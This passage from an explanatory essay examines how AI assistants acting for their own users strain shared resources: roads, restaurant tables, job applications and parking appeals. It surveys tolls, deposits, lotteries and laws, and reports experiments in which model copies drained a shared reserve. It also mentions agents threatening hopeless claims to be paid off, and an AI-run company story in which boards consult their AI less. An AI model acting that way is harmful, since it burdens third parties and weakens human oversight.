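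The question can also mislead an agent when the best outcome requires people to do different things. If every driver took Pigou's narrow road, the trip would take 60 minutes, but if every assistant avoided it for that reason, everyone would spend 60 minutes on the wide road instead. The assistant would do better to ask what would happen if every agent chose by flipping a coin, in which case the average trip would take about 45 minutes.

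Asking *What if everybody does that?* also works best when the people causing a problem are the ones who suffer from it, as with the fishers. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) has a prompt that asks a model to imagine what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. This would include the future tenants of the flats, though the model would have to guess what they want.

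Newer models still overuse shared resources when their instructions mention only their own needs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four copies of a model drew electricity from a shared reserve that partly refilled each round. The copies could not communicate, and each had to keep its own supply going. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they drained the reserve and later ran short.

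The agents could have avoided depleting the reserve by cutting some of their demand. The researchers calculated that even agents that cared only about their own supply would have sustained the reserve, as long as they gave each later round nearly as much weight as the current one. Agents that looked further ahead for their own users would therefore have helped everyone. The researchers did not test whether the sentence used in GovSim would have had the same effect.

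### Why one provider's restraint may not last

A careful agent may achieve little if the agents around it are not careful. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which fished sustainably, with GPT-4o-mini, which did not, and left out the added sentence. With four DeepSeek agents and one GPT agent, the lake lasted the full 12 months. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT agents, it lasted in only one run in three, and with two DeepSeek agents and three GPT agents, it collapsed in the first month. There were very few runs. The GPT agents did cut their catches when the others asked them to, but Ruth's assistant has no way to ask the other assistants in the queue.

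A provider that restrains its agents can also lose users. Suppose half of the hundred job seekers in the earlier example use a provider that limits each of them to ten applications, while the other half send a hundred each. Each restrained user gets about 0.18% of the interviews, and each of the others gets about 1.82%. A restrained user who switches providers gets roughly ten times as many interviews, but if they all switch, employers again receive 10,000 applications.

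*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this kind of switching. Each of 512 users had one of three models, with instructions to act either selfishly or for the group. The agents played games in which selfish choices benefited the individual but hurt the group, and users tended to copy others who had done better. In groups of 64, 9% to 19% of users still had the cooperative instruction at the end. On a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), these groups reached 4% to 23%. Groups of four reached 57% to 91%, partly because a small group was more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then did well enough for others to copy them.

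Real users would probably switch more slowly than the simulation assumes, because it leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching. It also assumes that users can compare results. In Anthropic's Project Deal, most people with weaker agents seem not to have noticed.

Some kinds of restraint disadvantage users much less. Suppose half the parties in Ruth's town have assistants that hold one table each, and the other half have assistants that hold three. If they book in random order, the 100 tables go to about 50 parties instead of 34. A restrained user is as likely as anyone else to be among the 50, and gives up only the choice between restaurants. Most people might tolerate that, so a provider could probably keep its users if its assistant refused to hold spare tables, but not if it limited job applications.

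Providers could avoid losing users by all adopting the same limit. But competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they will do for their customers. Such an agreement could also protect them from a new provider that served its users better.

### Whether restraint is disloyal

Ruth may accept that her assistant won't lie for her and still object if it sends ten applications when she asked for forty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe their users a duty of loyalty, as a trustee does to the people whose money she manages. A conflict of interest breaches this duty even if it does no harm. The paper is about assistants that agree with users to keep them engaged, but its argument also applies to restraint. A provider may limit applications to spare employers or to reduce its own computing costs. If restaurants pay it a commission, it may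 limit spare bookings to please them.

An assistant can answer much of the charge of disloyalty by telling the user what it won't do. If it says at the start that it will hold only one table, Ruth can accept this, book another herself or use a different assistant. If she accepts, it is still doing what she wants. If it holds one table without telling her, she may turn down a friend's invitation because she thinks she has two other tables in reserve.

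Disclosure doesn't remove the provider's conflict of interest, though. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* recommends that developers protect decisions affecting users from commercial pressure, which a notice on the screen would not do. Ruth also learns from the disclosure what she could gain by switching, so a provider that is more honest about its restraint may find that restraint harder to maintain.

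A gentler option is for the assistant to tell Ruth that the town is nearly full and ask whether she needs all three tables. A considerate user would often give up two, while someone who still has to find out which restaurant has a step-free entrance could keep all three for an hour. But this relies on people reading the question, and many would soon learn to press yes without reading it.

### A toll on Pigou's narrow road

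A platform can set a price based on what it knows, and an assistant can respond to that price without knowing anything about the other users. Each driver on Pigou's narrow road slows each of the others by 36 seconds, so when 50 are using it, one more delays them by 30 minutes in total. If people value their time at 20p a minute, the lost time is worth £6.

Suppose the town charges a £6 toll on the narrow road. With 50 drivers on each road, the narrow one takes 30 minutes and the wide one takes 60. Drivers value the half hour saved at exactly £6, so nobody gains by switching, and the even split is now an equilibrium.

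The toll alone leaves the drivers no better off, because those who save half an hour pay what the time is worth to them. The whole gain is the £300 the town collects each morning. If the town divides it equally among the 100 drivers, each is £3 better off.

The toll prices out the drivers who put a lower value on their time. Suppose 50 of the drivers would pay 30p to save a minute and the other 50 would pay only 10p. With the £6 toll, the first group takes the narrow road while the second takes the wide one.

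| Arrangement | Daily gain for a driver who would pay 30p a minute | Daily gain for a driver who would pay 10p a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers take turns on the narrow road | £4.50 | £1.50 |
| £6 toll, town keeps the money | £3 | Nothing |
| £6 toll, town shares the money equally | £6 | £3 |

These gains are relative to having no toll, when everyone's journey takes 60 minutes. Drivers who are priced out therefore lose nothing, but they gain only if the town shares the money. If it does, they do better than they would by taking turns. The toll's weakness is that willingness to pay depends on income as well as need, so a cleaner who could lose her job for being late may still be unable to pay 30p a minute.

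### Deposits, lotteries and limits

A fee is harder to justify for a parking challenge, because the council owes the driver a decision. A deposit that the council returns if she wins would be fairer. With a £5 deposit, Ruth's challenge with a 2% chance of success would no longer be worth filing, since she would gain £1.40 on average and lose £4.90. She would still file the one with an 80% chance, which would gain her £56 on average and lose her £1. The deposit would deter only people who have less than about a 7% chance of winning, underestimate their chances or cannot spare £5. The council could waive it for people on low incomes.

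Restaurants could charge £10 for each table a party releases after noon. An assistant holding two spare bookings would then have a reason to release them by noon, which would leave more time for parties still looking for a table to find them.

A lottery removes the advantage of checking a website every minute. A restaurant could collect requests for a week and then draw names. Holding each request for a random few minutes would also reduce the advantage of being a second faster, though people would have to wait briefly. But when assistants make entry almost effortless, lotteries attract people who hardly care about winning. Suppose 300 parties would pay £20 for one of 100 tables and another 600 would pay £2. If all 900 enter, two-thirds of the tables are likely to go to the second group. If winners have to pay £5, only the first group enters, but the charge also excludes anyone who badly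 wants a table and can't afford it.

A limit per person or a lottery with one entry each works only if the platform can count people. Ruth could use three assistants, or ask three friends to enter for the same dinner. A digital label on each request could show that an agent sent it and for whom, and the council could then apply its limit to drivers rather than accounts. Users would lose some privacy, and possibly access, because a site that can identify agents can also block them. Some AI traffic is harmful enough to justify blocking. Willis and colleagues note that programs collecting training data have accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline. But a shop may want to block agents because they make it easier for customers to compare prices.

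### What existing laws cover

Laws on reservations and tickets mostly target resale and evasion. New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act of 2024 stops outside websites from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without its written agreement, and Florida and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025. All three states were responding to people who booked popular tables and sold them. These laws probably don't cover an assistant that holds three free reservations for its own user, because it sells nothing, but diners who can't find a table are just as badly off.

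The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits for events at venues holding more than 200 people. An assistant can legally buy Ruth two tickets through the ordinary queue, but it may break the law if it bypasses the queue. The seller, who knows how many tickets there are, sets the limit, and the law stops competitors from profiting by ignoring it. The law also has to be enforced, and the Federal Trade Commission did not announce its first cases until 2021.

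US courts are still deciding how far a website can use the law to keep out a customer's agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to the Indian Express article *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing customer accounts covertly and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don’t have eyeballs" for its advertising. A judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026.

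On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that ban. It found that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken the federal computer-hacking law or its Californian counterpart, because the user is the one who accesses the site, with the tool's help (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September it left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

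Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the ruling depends on the facts presented. One of those facts, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), was that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. A court might rule differently on an agent that shops for weeks without instructions. The ruling also concerns only a temporary ban, so Amazon could still win the case. Even if Perplexity broke no hacking law, that alone would not require a site to admit agents or serve them on the same terms as people.

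If the user is the one accessing the site, it seems natural to apply the site's limits to users as well. A shop could then allow each customer two of a scarce item, whether she or her assistant places the order. That would protect other customers without forcing anyone to shop by hand.

Governments could also use taxes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that taxes can discourage harmful uses of AI, compensate the people it harms and pay for oversight. They warn that the harm may be hard to measure, that the tax may fall on the wrong people and that companies may move to avoid it. For queues, the main difficulty is measuring the harm. A general tax on AI services would make it more expensive for Ruth to ask about a diagnosis, even though her question delays nobody, and would charge the same for a parking challenge in a quiet week as in a busy one. The council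 could instead raise or lower its own deposit as its queue grows or shrinks.

A law that fixed such amounts would soon be out of date. Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system's behaviour within days, while legislation can take years. A legislature might do better to let councils and restaurants set their own limits, and to require providers to respect them.

### Whether agents would bargain the problem away

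If agents are good at making deals, perhaps nobody has to restrain them. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that people can resolve an externality by bargaining if it is clear who has which rights, everyone affected can take part, bargaining costs almost nothing and the parties can rely on each other to keep the agreement.

In a busy month, Ruth's weak challenge is worth £1.28 to her and costs other drivers £3.80 in total. If she has a right to file, they could pay her £2 not to, which would leave her 72p better off and save them £1.80. If they have a right to a fast decision, she would have to pay them £3.80 for permission to file, which is more than the challenge is worth to her. She drops the challenge either way, but she is paid for it only if she has the right to file. People would not haggle over £2, but their agents could do it for a fraction of a penny.

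Two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, disagreed in 2021 about whether aligned agents would make such deals. Critch imagined AI-run companies competing to produce more and more until they used up resources that people need to live. Christiano asked why aligned systems would allow this. He argued that an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would warn them, and would work to secure food and clean air if these were running out. To him, the story sounded like ordinary misalignment in individual systems, or a failure to bargain that Critch had not explained.

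Critch replied that it was a failure to bargain. In his story, each company's board tells its AI to consult it less often, because companies that stop to consult lose business. The AI may warn that its decisions will then reflect the board's wishes less faithfully, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wants all the companies to slow down, but none can arrange it. Another participant suggested that aligned AI systems could solve this by designing more cooperative successors.

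Christiano's challenge suggests a useful test, which is whether any agent makes a decision that fails its own user. The agents that lost an hour a day by staying on a crowded road did fail their users, so better agents might solve that problem. On Pigou's narrow road, no agent's decision fails its user. An assistant there could tell its user that all the drivers would gain from taking turns, as Christiano would expect, but it would still have to get the others to agree.

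For parking challenges, the first obstacle to negotiation is identifying the drivers affected. Ruth mostly delays drivers who file after her, and some of them have not been fined yet, so they don't know they have a stake and cannot send agents to negotiate. Paying people not to file challenges also rewards threats. If an assistant can collect £2 for dropping a hopeless challenge, it has a reason to threaten one for every fine, including fines its user never meant to contest.

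Holdouts are a further problem. If 99 of the hundred job seekers agree to send ten applications each, the last one can refuse, send a hundred and get about 9% of the interviews. She will therefore want a large payment to join, and everyone else has the same reason to wait and be last. A law that binds all hundred avoids this problem. Mill made this argument about the nine-hour day.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives some evidence of what happens when agents can bind one another. Agents in a version of the GovSim lake could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. When there were enough fish for everyone, groups that could make rules lasted 12 months without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could only talk. The difference could still be due to chance once the analysis corrects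 for the number of comparisons.

When the lake could not feed all five agents, rule-making hardly helped, and only 2.5% of groups succeeded. Agents often proposed removing a member, but in the standard version of the experiment, across plentiful and scarce lakes, they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the member to be removed. Starting the group with a shared fund of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, almost always because the agents shared the money out and kept everyone. Agreement was easier when the group could compensate members who would otherwise lose, as Coase's argument suggests. Job seekers competing for a fixed number of interviews have no such fund unless someone else provides it.

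Agents may also make deals at the expense of people who have no agent. Suppose 80 parties with assistants and 20 who book by phone each want one of a town's 80 restaurant tables. The assistants could agree to take one table each as soon as bookings open, which would end the hoarding of spare tables but leave none for the people who phone. Those 20 parties need someone to act for them, and the restaurants could do so by reserving a proportional share of the tables, 16, for phone bookings.
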